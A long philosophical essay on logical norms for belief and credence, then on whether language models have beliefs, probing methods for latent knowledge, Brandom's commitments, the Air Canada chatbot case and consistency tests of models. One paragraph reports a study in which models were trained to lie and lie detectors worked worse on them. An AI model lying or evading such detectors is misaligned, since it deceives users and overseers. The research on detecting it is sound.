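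Some conflicts between attitudes seem to have a right and a wrong resolution. Suppose a juror judges that the evidence proves the defendant guilty but does not believe that he is guilty. The juror could resolve the conflict by deciding that the evidence was weak, but this would be wrong if he had no new reason to doubt it. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, denied that all requirements of rationality have wide scope. Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, clarified that his argument was about processes, the ways people move from one set of attitudes to another, and held that some requirements on processes have narrow scope. A wide-scope norm can still correctly identify a faulty set of beliefs even if it is a poor guide to repairing them.

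### Obvious implications

Wide scope does not deal with clutter or with very long proofs. One response to clutter requires only that people not disbelieve the conclusion. Someone who believes that the earth is round can then ignore the Martian elephants. But this also lets Maria believe both premises, think about whether the library is open, and decline to take a view. Field instead counts implicit beliefs, which are dispositions to believe something if the question comes up.

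The simplest response to the problem of long proofs is to restrict the norm to implications the person knows about. MacFarlane objected that the less logic people knew, the freer they would then be to believe whatever they pleased. This seems backward, since people study logic partly to find out what is already wrong with their beliefs.

Field restricts the norm to obvious implications, whether or not the person has noticed them. He admits that what counts as obvious varies with both the person being judged and the person judging. Another option is to list some simple rules, such as modus ponens, and apply the norm only to single steps. A person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic then has no obligation to believe a distant theorem, though she may acquire one after working through the steps. Even short proofs can be hard to find. Bertrand Russell refuted the assumption that every condition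 determines a set in a few lines, by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Each step is obvious once someone has thought of that set, but it took a long time for anyone to think of it.

Even a successful bridge principle might not give logic the special status that Harman denied it. Someone who believes that a ball is red ought also to believe that it is coloured, although this inference depends on the meaning of "red" and not on logical form. The same norm seems to apply to logically valid inferences. Defenders of bridge principles can accept this, since they need only show that logical consequence constrains belief, even if other kinds of consequence may do so too.

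### Field's inequality

These principles treat belief as all or nothing. But the historian may be almost certain of one claim and only fairly confident of another. Philosophers represent this with credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Field proposes that if A₁, …, Aₙ obviously imply C, a person's credences, written cr, should satisfy the following inequality:

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

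To see why, define a person's doubt about a statement as 1 minus her credence in it. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. Doubt about the conclusion should therefore be no greater than the total doubt about the premises:

1 − cr(C) ≤ (1 − cr(A₁)) + … + (1 − cr(Aₙ))

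Rearranging this gives Field's inequality. The table shows how quickly small doubts add up. Its last column gives the probability that all the premises are true if they are independent.

| Premises | Calculation | Minimum credence in the conclusion | All premises true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0.9 | 1.8 − 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 10 at 0.95 | 9.5 − 9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 20 at 0.95 | 19 − 19 | 0 | 0.36 |
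| 100 at 0.999 | 99.9 − 99 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

With twenty premises at 0.95, the inequality sets a lower bound of 0 on the credence in the conclusion, which rules nothing out. A person could therefore be confident of every premise, recognize that the argument is valid, and still reasonably reject the conclusion. An argument with a hundred premises can support a credence of 0.9 in its conclusion only if the premises are nearly certain.

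The last column is higher because it uses an extra assumption about how the premises are related. Without one, no higher minimum would be correct in general. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, someone should have a credence of 0.999 that any given ticket will lose and 0 that they all will, which equals the minimum the inequality gives, 999 − 999 = 0.

Field's inequality has some familiar special cases. If every premise has a credence of 1, the conclusion must too. If there is only one premise, the conclusion must have at least as high a credence as that premise. If there are no premises, the conclusion is a logical truth and must have a credence of 1. The inequality has wide scope, because a person who violates it can either raise her credence in the conclusion or lower her credence in some of the premises.

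The inequality also limits confidence in inconsistent statements. Because of explosion, an inconsistent set implies even statements that should have a credence of 0, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". Putting 0 on the left-hand side shows that credences in n inconsistent statements can add up to at most n − 1. Maria's credences in her two premises and "the library is closed" can therefore total at most 2. If she gives each statement 0.95, the total is 2.85, so she has to lower at least one of them considerably.

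### The preface paradox again

Suppose the historian has a credence of 0.99 in each of her 300 claims. Field's inequality sets no minimum above zero for her credence that they are all true, because 297 − 299 is negative. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she can be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. That credence and her credences in the 300 claims add up to 297.95, which is below the limit of 300.

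Field treats outright belief as a credence above some high threshold that depends on context. With a threshold of 0.9, the historian believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false, so her beliefs are inconsistent even though her credences are coherent. On this view, the consistency norm for outright belief is wrong in such cases, and several philosophers have abandoned it.

MacFarlane kept a strict norm and concluded that the historian has conflicting obligations, so she falls short whatever she does. A milder proposal is that she has a reason to believe the book has no mistakes but a stronger reason to be modest. Both proposals seem less plausible than the graded treatment. If 300 small doubts add up and she therefore rejects the claim that her book has no mistakes, it is hard to see what she has done wrong, or why she would still have a reason to believe the claim.

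Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran proposed a weaker standard for outright belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a set of beliefs is acceptable unless some alternative set is at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in some. The historian can pass this test because giving up any of her well-researched claims would make her less accurate in some situations where that claim is true.

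### How far logic constrains credences

Many philosophers hold that credences should also be probabilistically coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. Logical truths must have a credence of 1, no credence may be negative, and the credence that one of two incompatible statements is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. A person who violates these axioms may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

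Probabilistic coherence is a stronger requirement than Field's inequality. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.3 in no rain can satisfy the inequality, but the probability axioms require the two numbers to add up to 1. Daoust (2020) lists coherence among the requirements whose authority is in dispute.

Skovgaard Olsen reports David Christensen's view that probability theory is ordinary logic applied to graded beliefs. For example, "it is raining" entails "it is raining or snowing", so the axioms require at least as much credence in the second statement as in the first. Critics reply that the constraints on belief then come entirely from probability theory and that logic adds nothing. This seems overstated, because the axioms refer to logical truth and incompatibility, so applying them requires some logic. But logic alone does not determine the numbers. A person can coherently have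 a credence of 0.01 that whales are mammals, as long as her other credences fit.

No computer can achieve full coherence either. Field notes that no algorithm can identify exactly the logical truths of a rich language. If a computable assignment of credences to the statements of arithmetic gives 1 to every logical truth, it must also give 1 to something that contradicts very elementary arithmetic. He therefore focuses on particular constraints, such as "my credence in this statement is at least one half", rather than complete assignments. People adopt such constraints as questions arise and adjust them when they discover a conflict.

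### Does consistency matter apart from the evidence?

Kolodny (2005) raised a more basic challenge, arguing that there is no general reason to do what rationality requires. People who notice a conflict in their beliefs feel some pressure to change them, but he attributed this pressure to their beliefs about what reasons they have. Maria thinks the locked doors are excellent evidence that the library is closed, and this thought is enough to make her reconsider her premises. She does not need a further reason to be consistent. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he called the belief in requirements of "formal coherence as such" a myth.

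Kolodny's argument is most convincing for a simple contradiction. If someone believes both p and not p, the evidence cannot sufficiently support both, so at least one of the beliefs is at fault whether or not she holds the other. If the evidence favours p, she could restore consistency by giving up p and keeping not p, but this would make her beliefs worse. Accepting a norm that counts this change as progress would mean valuing what he calls "psychic tidiness" for its own sake.

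The argument does not carry over to large sets of beliefs, because the evidence can support each of the historian's 301 beliefs even though together they are inconsistent. This hardly helps the defender of consistency, since following the evidence in the preface case seems right even when it leads to inconsistency.

Broome replied that Kolodny assumes that the evidence never permits a choice between believing p and believing not p. Suppose the surviving letters leave it open whether a king knew of a plot, so that one historian may reasonably believe that he knew and another that he did not. A third historian who believed both would be making a mistake, and since the evidence permits each belief alone, something besides the evidence would have to explain what is wrong with the combination. Kolodny can answer that historians with evenly balanced evidence should suspend judgement, so the dispute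 depends on whether evidence ever permits either belief. According to Daoust, Broome is convinced that people ought to be consistent but has found no satisfactory argument for it.

Alex Worsnip's reply relies on cases where people have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. Imagine a doctor who correctly infers from test results that a patient has an infection. She then learns that she has taken a drug that usually makes people misread such results, although it has not affected her. The results still support the diagnosis, but she has strong evidence that they do not. If she follows the evidence on each question, she will believe both that the patient has an infection and that her evidence does not support this. Holding both beliefs is incoherent, and Worsnip argues that the incoherence does not come from any failure to respond to evidence.

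If he is right, some requirements of coherence don't reduce to evidence. But the doctor's two beliefs are logically consistent, since the patient could have an infection even if her evidence doesn't support that diagnosis. The example therefore doesn't directly defend the norm against inconsistent beliefs. Rosa, in *Coherence and Knowability*, suggests that incoherent attitudes are a problem because they cannot all be knowledge. This would explain the doctor's case, because she cannot know that the patient has an infection if her evidence doesn't support it. It would also explain what is wrong with believing a contradiction. But the historian's beliefs cannot all be knowledge either, so defenders of this explanation need to say why she is not at fault, or accept that she is.

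Even if Kolodny is right, logic still affects what people should believe, because it limits what the evidence can support. If A implies B, then B is never less probable than A on the same evidence. This is Field's inequality for one premise, applied to evidence instead of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any evidence in favour of A should also count in favour of B, but that is not quite right. Suppose a card is drawn at random from a full deck, A is "this card is the ace of hearts", and B is "this card is the ace of hearts or a black card". Learning that the card is red raises the probability of A from 1/52 to 1/26, but lowers the probability of B from 27/52 to 1/26.

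### Whose logic?

A norm that refers to valid arguments also depends on which arguments are valid, and logicians disagree about that. Intuitionists, for example, reject the step from "not not A" to A, which classical logic allows. Field imagines that classical logic is correct but that Bob has made a serious and so far unanswered case for a weaker logic. Bob usually reasons by the weaker logic, but occasionally slips into a classical inference that it does not allow. Judged by classical logic, the slips are fine and his usual practice is mistaken, because he fails to draw conclusions that he should, yet the slips are what seem irrational.

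One solution is to judge people by the logic they accept, or the one they have most reason to accept. But then anyone who is wrong about logic has no obligation to follow the correct one. MacFarlane held that Bob is still obliged to follow the correct logic, but that Bob's arguments against it give him competing obligations. Field thinks that we judge other people's reasoning mainly by the logic we accept ourselves, but sometimes by theirs, and he doubts that there is any further fact about what Bob ought to do.

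Classical and intuitionist logicians disagree about more than the word "valid". In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field (2015) observes that two people can agree about every formal fact, including which arguments are valid in which system, and still disagree about which arguments are valid. He explains the remaining disagreement as one about how to constrain belief. The classical logician thinks it is a mistake to accept "it is not the case that not A" while refusing to accept A, and the intuitionist does not.

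Logical pluralists hold that several logics are equally correct, so the two sides in a dispute over logic may simply be following different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people don't choose logical norms the way they choose a game. If two logics both preserve truth and one of them allows more conclusions, anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer it.

Field's inequality can be combined with any of these logics, but its effects depend on which one is used. In classical logic, A and not A together entail any statement (explosion), so a credence of 0.8 in A and 0.7 in not A would require a credence of at least 0.5 in every statement. The sensible response is to lower the original credences. In a paraconsistent logic, credences in A and not A may add up to more than 1.

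### The norm that survives

A modest norm survives these objections. When someone considers the premises and conclusion of an obviously valid argument, her credences in them ought to satisfy Field's inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many defenders of the consistency norm use it only to evaluate beliefs against an ideal, without blaming people who fall short or telling them what to do next. The graded norm can be read the same way. It rules out a combination of credences, and which of them should change depends on the evidence. Even if Kolodny is right and the norm has no authority of its own, anyone who violates it has at least one credence that the evidence does not support, provided that the credences the evidence does support are coherent.

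How much an inconsistency matters depends on how many statements it involves. The average credence in n inconsistent statements can be at most (n − 1)/n. For Maria's three statements the limit is about 0.67, so she cannot be confident of all three and has to reconsider at least one. For the historian's 301 statements the limit is about 0.997, and her average credence is already below that, so she can leave her beliefs as they are until she learns which claim is mistaken.

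## Does a language model hold anything that logical norms could apply to?

Field's inequality constrains credences, and the simpler norms of implication and consistency constrain beliefs. To show that a language model breaks one of these norms, someone has to identify something attributable to the model that can be consistent or inconsistent. It might be a belief inside the network, a stable disposition to answer questions in a certain way, or a public commitment that somebody must defend or withdraw. Which of these exist determines whether a contradiction in the model's text is a fault in the model, and who should correct it.

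### Searching the network for beliefs

When a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations may carry information that the model's answers don't reveal. A model that learned to imitate human writing might repeat a common misconception even though its activations distinguish it from the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for this information without telling their program which statements were true. They reasoned that a representation of truth must give a statement and its denial opposite values, and that few other features would do so.

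Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself no longer separates the two groups.
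4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, by adjusting its weights until a penalty is as small as possible.

If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text, the penalty for that pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 to every text.

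| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's number depends on how far along that direction a text's activations lie. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ throughout leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty can't be used to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both labellings and kept the better result, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

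Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the right answers were still in the network when the model gave wrong ones. But the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

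### What else adds up to one

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalty does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Each pair then adds up to 1 and includes a 0, so the penalty is zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists in principle. A simple probe might be unable to produce these outputs, or fitting might never find one that does.

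They therefore tested the method in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review. The probes then mostly found Alice's opinion. Her opinion may have been a good guide to how such a text would continue, but in that case the method cannot separate what a model represents as true from what it represents a character as thinking.

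Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method with LLaMA 30b on simple sentences and their negations. The penalties were low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers examined, the probes' outputs averaged at least 0.96 for sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 for sentences with one. These probes were mostly detecting the word "not", whose presence subtracting the averages was supposed to hide. Better preparation of the data might fix this, though *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the most prominent difference is removed, the next most prominent need not be knowledge either.

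Levinstein and Herrmann also have an argument that doesn't depend on the data. The probability that whales breathe air and most people believe it and the probability that this is not so sum to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the same condition as a probe for "true". Checking every axiom of probability would rule out some rivals but would not isolate truth, so a consistency condition is a poor way to find a candidate for belief, though it can rule one out.

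Even a successful probe could at best show what the model accepts, not its credences. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its penalty by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model may be. Nobody could therefore use the probe's numbers to check Field's inequality.

Researchers can instead train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes, applied to one layer, classified 82% of scientific statements correctly but only 37% of negated ones. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised the second figure only to 57%. Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare using one to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but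 they aren't his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. To count as a belief, a pattern in the network must affect what the model does.

In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied them in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and got more encouraging results. In large models, their probes separated true statements from false ones well, and shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

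How much that last result matters depends on whether coherence is a condition for being a belief or a norm for beliefs. If beliefs must be perfectly coherent, these representations don't qualify, but neither does anything in a human mind. If coherence is a norm, believers can fall short of it, and one might expect moderate coherence from a believer that often does. The criteria should require enough coherence to make the word "belief" useful while leaving room for mistakes, but there is no agreed threshold.

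It is harder to use these methods to show that a model believes one thing and asserts another. *Did you lie?* reports an experiment in which researchers trained 13 models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on models that had been trained to lie.

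### Dispositions to answer

Perhaps what a model believes depends on how it behaves rather than on what is inside the network. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a view, summarized by Goldstein and Lederman, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. If a model believes to degree 0.9 that whales breathe air, that single number should predict its answer when asked whether they do, its answer when asked whether they don't, and the bets it would accept. Some earlier studies found that models' actions did not match their stated beliefs, or that their stated probabilities violated the axioms of probability.

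On this view, logic helps to determine what a model's beliefs are. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that attributing beliefs requires some standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" both to "Do whales breathe air?" and to "Is it false that whales breathe air?" It might have contradictory beliefs, no belief on the subject, or one belief and a habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests. More questions can help to decide between these explanations. If the model also answers "yes" to "Do whales lay eggs?" and "Are whales reptiles?", the habit is the best explanation, so on this view the model did not have contradictory beliefs about whether whales breathe air.

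It is hard to tell what a model holds because its answers depend on many other things, including the wording of the question and any role the model has been assigned. Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings per set of questions, and the models' accuracy varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. The models dated from 2022 or earlier, and current ones may vary less. But assigned roles will still affect the answers of better models, because users want them to. For example, a model should answer that the Earth is flat if a novelist has asked it to play a flat-earther.

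Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that no prompt, however clever, can reveal what a model really thinks independent of context. They note that researchers have the same trouble with people, whose answers also change with the wording of a question, perhaps because they take the wording as a clue. But we can also watch what people do. Someone who keeps buying shares in a company presumably thinks it will do well, whatever he tells his friends. Levinstein and Herrmann wrote in 2023 that a model's only behaviour is text. That objection is weaker now that models also operate software, although their actions depend on context too.

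None of this rules out belief, and neither does a model's training to predict the next token, which sceptics often cite. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, so whether a model does so is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the argument that such training prevents a model from representing the world. But an investigator who charges a model with inconsistency has to compare answers from the same role and similar contexts. Contradictions within a role still matter, just as a novelist would want to know if the flat-earther contradicted himself within the novel.

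### Recognizing a mistake

Some philosophers hold that logic is constitutive of thinking, which means that nothing counts as thinking unless the laws of logic apply to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea by comparing traffic laws with the rules of chess. A driver who ignores traffic laws is still driving, but someone who persistently breaks the rules of chess and doesn't care when an opponent objects is no longer playing chess.

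This view allows for mistakes, since a chess player who makes an illegal move by accident is still playing chess if he would take it back. Thinkers also don't have to be able to state the rules, as long as they acknowledge the authority of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for this, based on William Taschek's reading of Gottlob Frege. A thinker must be able to recognize logical mistakes, her own and other people's, when she is sincere and reflective, perhaps with some prompting.

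Suppose a model tells Maria that the library opens every weekday, that today is a weekday and that the library is closed today. When she points out the conflict, the model replies that it should have allowed for public holidays. This reply is not enough to show that the model can recognise an inconsistency, because a model that gives way whenever a user objects would produce much the same reply. A fair test would also challenge consistent statements. If the model withdrew something in 95 of 100 inconsistent cases and 90 of 100 consistent ones, the result would mostly show that it gives way to objections. If it withdrew something in 95 of the inconsistent cases but only 5 of the consistent ones, that would be good evidence that it can tell the difference.

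Even a model that did this well would not satisfy everyone. The proof assistant Lean also catches logical mistakes, and nobody concludes that it thinks. Taschek's test concerns mistakes in a thinker's own judgements, and it requires her to be sincere. A sceptic can say that a model has no judgements and cannot be sincere, so its corrections don't count. We can't use the test to settle this, because we must already know which outputs are judgements before we can apply it. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett also tie having concepts to logic, but they require that others can interpret the system as at least minimally sensitive to logical norms. By that standard, a model that reliably corrected real contradictions and stood by consistent statements would have a much better claim to having concepts.

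### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's account of conversation starts from what people say in public. A speaker who asserts a claim takes on a commitment, an obligation to defend the claim against appropriate challenges. If she can meet those challenges, she is also entitled to the claim, and others may then repeat it and refer doubters back to her. Each participant keeps score of the others' commitments and entitlements.

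Brandom distinguishes the commitments speakers acknowledge from the further commitments that follow from them. Skovgaard Olsen gives the example of someone who asserts that Berlin is north of Behrendorf and that Copenhagen is south of Behrendorf. These claims also commit her to their consequence, that Berlin is north of Copenhagen, even if she never thought of it. A scorekeeper may hold her to this and point out that it is false, and she must then withdraw one of her claims. Brandom discusses inferences like this one, which depend on the meaning of words, and Skovgaard Olsen extends the idea to logical consequence.

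This avoids several of Harman's objections. A speaker doesn't have to work out every consequence of her claims, only to answer for those that someone raises, and nobody will raise the ones about Martian elephants. Scorekeepers may trace consequences but don't have to trace them all. If a speaker contradicts herself, they don't treat her as committed to everything, as explosion might suggest. Brandom compares her to someone who has promised to be in two places at once. She has taken on obligations she can't meet, so scorekeepers stop treating her as entitled to those claims. Others should no longer rely on her word for them, which limits the harm by keeping the contradiction from spreading.

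On this account, logical norms apply to a speaker who accepts that others may fairly challenge her when her statements are inconsistent or have unacceptable consequences, even if she cannot avoid these problems without help. Applying these norms does not require access to her private beliefs. This makes the account attractive for language models, because anyone can check their statements. The remaining question is whose commitments those statements are.

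### Whose commitments?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism, Brandom's theory of meaning, suits language models well. Inferentialism explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in inference and by the norms of the people who use it, rather than starting from a link between words and the world. It can be applied without first deciding whether a model has intentions or consciousness. Arai and Tsugawa locate norms in the stage of training that relies on human raters.

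Their argument may explain how a model's sentences can have meaning, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the model is committed to them. A sentence in a phrase book also has meaning, and the phrase book isn't committed to it. Training by raters does resemble the way a community corrects its members. But a rater who marks a response down doesn't ask the model to defend it, and the model need not keep track of the rater's commitments in return.

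Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom to reach a nearly opposite conclusion. In his view, people enforce what counts as correct and are accountable, and a model's output has standing only if people take it up. The model makes moves in the conversation without undertaking commitments. To be committed is to be in a position where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences. He therefore holds that no behaviour could show that a model has commitments, however capable the model becomes, and that accurate reports about its own internal states could not show it either.

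If Fenoglio is right, a model could pass every version of Taschek's test and still have no commitments. Many social positions work this way. Reasoning like a judge doesn't make someone a judge, for example, so the theory isn't suspect just because passing the test wouldn't refute it. But people create such positions and could create one for machines, so his conclusion need not be permanent. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do this. Users already keep a partial score on models. They hold a model to what it said earlier in a conversation and stop relying on it after too many mistakes, but they can't make it pay for the damage.

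Brandom's norms can apply to text even if the writer has no commitments. One norm is that a claim should be no stronger than the speaker's entitlement to it. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people and found that the models' essays had more rhetorical display relative to markers of real evidence or uncertainty. The measure is rough because it counts stylistic devices without checking whether the claims have support, but it still gives an editor something to correct.

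### The Air Canada chatbot

A Canadian case shows how a statement can bind someone even if the machine that produced it is committed to nothing. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Its reply was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website where the airline said it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

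In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

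The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate and that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer. It did not enforce the answer as a promise, but the airline was still held responsible for it, which is roughly what Brandom means by a commitment. Skovgaard Olsen notes that people can take over the commitments of others, as scholars do when they defend a dead philosopher. An operator that puts a model in front of customers may have to take over the commitments in the model's statements, including statements it never saw.

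The chatbot's answer and the linked page could not both be true. If we treat both as statements by the airline, the airline contradicted itself, and it could have discovered this by comparing the two texts.

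## Can logic find a language model's contradictions?

Someone who compared the Air Canada chatbot's answer with the page it linked to could have seen that one of them was wrong, even without knowing the airline's real policy. Consistency tests use the same idea. A tester asks a language model several questions whose true answers must have a known logical relation, and checks whether the model's answers have it too. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know any of the right answers, which makes these tests attractive for forecasts and for systems that outperform the people judging them.

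### Testing systems stronger than their judges

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the cup, so the forecaster should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and we know this before the tournament starts. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to introduce a general method, which they tried first on chess.

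Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any person, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No human expert can say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct. But if a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change. Fluri and colleagues compared 200,000 such positions with their rotations and reflections. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. They also checked whether the rating stayed roughly the same after the program's recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, that move cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0%.

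Large errors were rare, and became rarer when the program searched further ahead. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. However, when Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a program that looked for troublesome positions, they found up to nine times as many severe failures. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence about what a determined opponent could find.

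Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. We can see this is a problem without knowing who deserved bail. The test does assume that a worse record should never help a suspect, which is a premise about justice and not a rule of logic.

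### Five logical relations

Richardson and colleagues used five relations to test twelve pre-trained models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families. For each example, they used the statements' rescaled token probabilities to calculate the probability that the relation holds, treating the statements as independent. A model passes an example if this probability is higher than it would be if every statement had a probability of 0.5.

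| Relation | Example | Probability with every statement at 0.5 | Examples passed, from worst model to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A golden retriever either is a dog or is not a dog | 0.5 | 15.9% to 23.1% |
| Exclusive kinds | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, but not both | 0.5 | 48.7% to 68.2% |
| Exclusive places | Paris is in France or in Germany, but not both | 0.5 | 9.1% to 31.5% |
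| Implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 0.75 | 45.2% to 82.8% |
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | 0.875 | 35.2% to 81.0% |

A model can fail these tests without contradicting itself. In the first three rows, a model passes only if it puts one statement above 0.5 and the other below. A model that gives 0.9 to both "is a dog" and "is not a dog" fails, but so does one that gives 0.1 to both, even though it has accepted neither. The low negation scores therefore don't mean that the models contradicted themselves on about 80% of the examples.

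The implication test has the opposite bias. An implication is false only when its first statement is true and its second is false, so if a model gives the two statements probabilities p and q, the implication's probability is 1 − p(1 − q). For a golden retriever, a model that gives 0.1 to both "dog" and "mammal" gets 0.91 and passes. A model that gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.6 to "mammal" gets 0.64 and fails, although both of its probabilities are more accurate.

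This may partly explain why larger models often did worse. On transitivity, the smallest Gemma-3 model passed 81.0% of examples and the largest passed 40.4%. Richardson and colleagues found that the smallest model assigned the broader conclusion a probability 0.17 higher, on average, than the specific premise, while the largest assigned it a probability 0.24 lower. Since every dog is a mammal, "mammal" should never be less probable than "dog". But people who write "a golden retriever is a" probably continue with "dog" much more often than with "mammal", and a larger model is better at predicting what people write. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Asking a model questions directly is a better way to find out what it would assert.

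### The same question in other words

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, did this with 350 families of questions. Each family has a basic question and four reformulations, for 1,750 questions in all. One basic question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The reformulations include:

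- replacing the conditional with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent
- asking whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet
- asking whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the right answer
- changing only the grammar, for example by using the passive voice.

The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and it passes a family only if all five answers are correct. This rule is stricter than requiring consistency, because a model that made the same mistake in all five versions would be consistent but still fail. The rule also required Gu and Chen to know the right answers.

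GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. If its mistakes had been independent and equally common in every version, it would have passed about 95%. It got 98.7% of the pairs right when the grammar changed, but only 72.4% with the contrapositive. So the model mainly struggled with logical operations, and an accuracy test on the basic questions would not have revealed this.

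The larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families with its reasoning setting at none. Gu and Chen then raised the setting to high, which makes the model work through a problem at length before answering. The overall score stayed at 86.6%, but the scores for individual categories changed a great deal.

| Category (50 families each) | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
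| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("every", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
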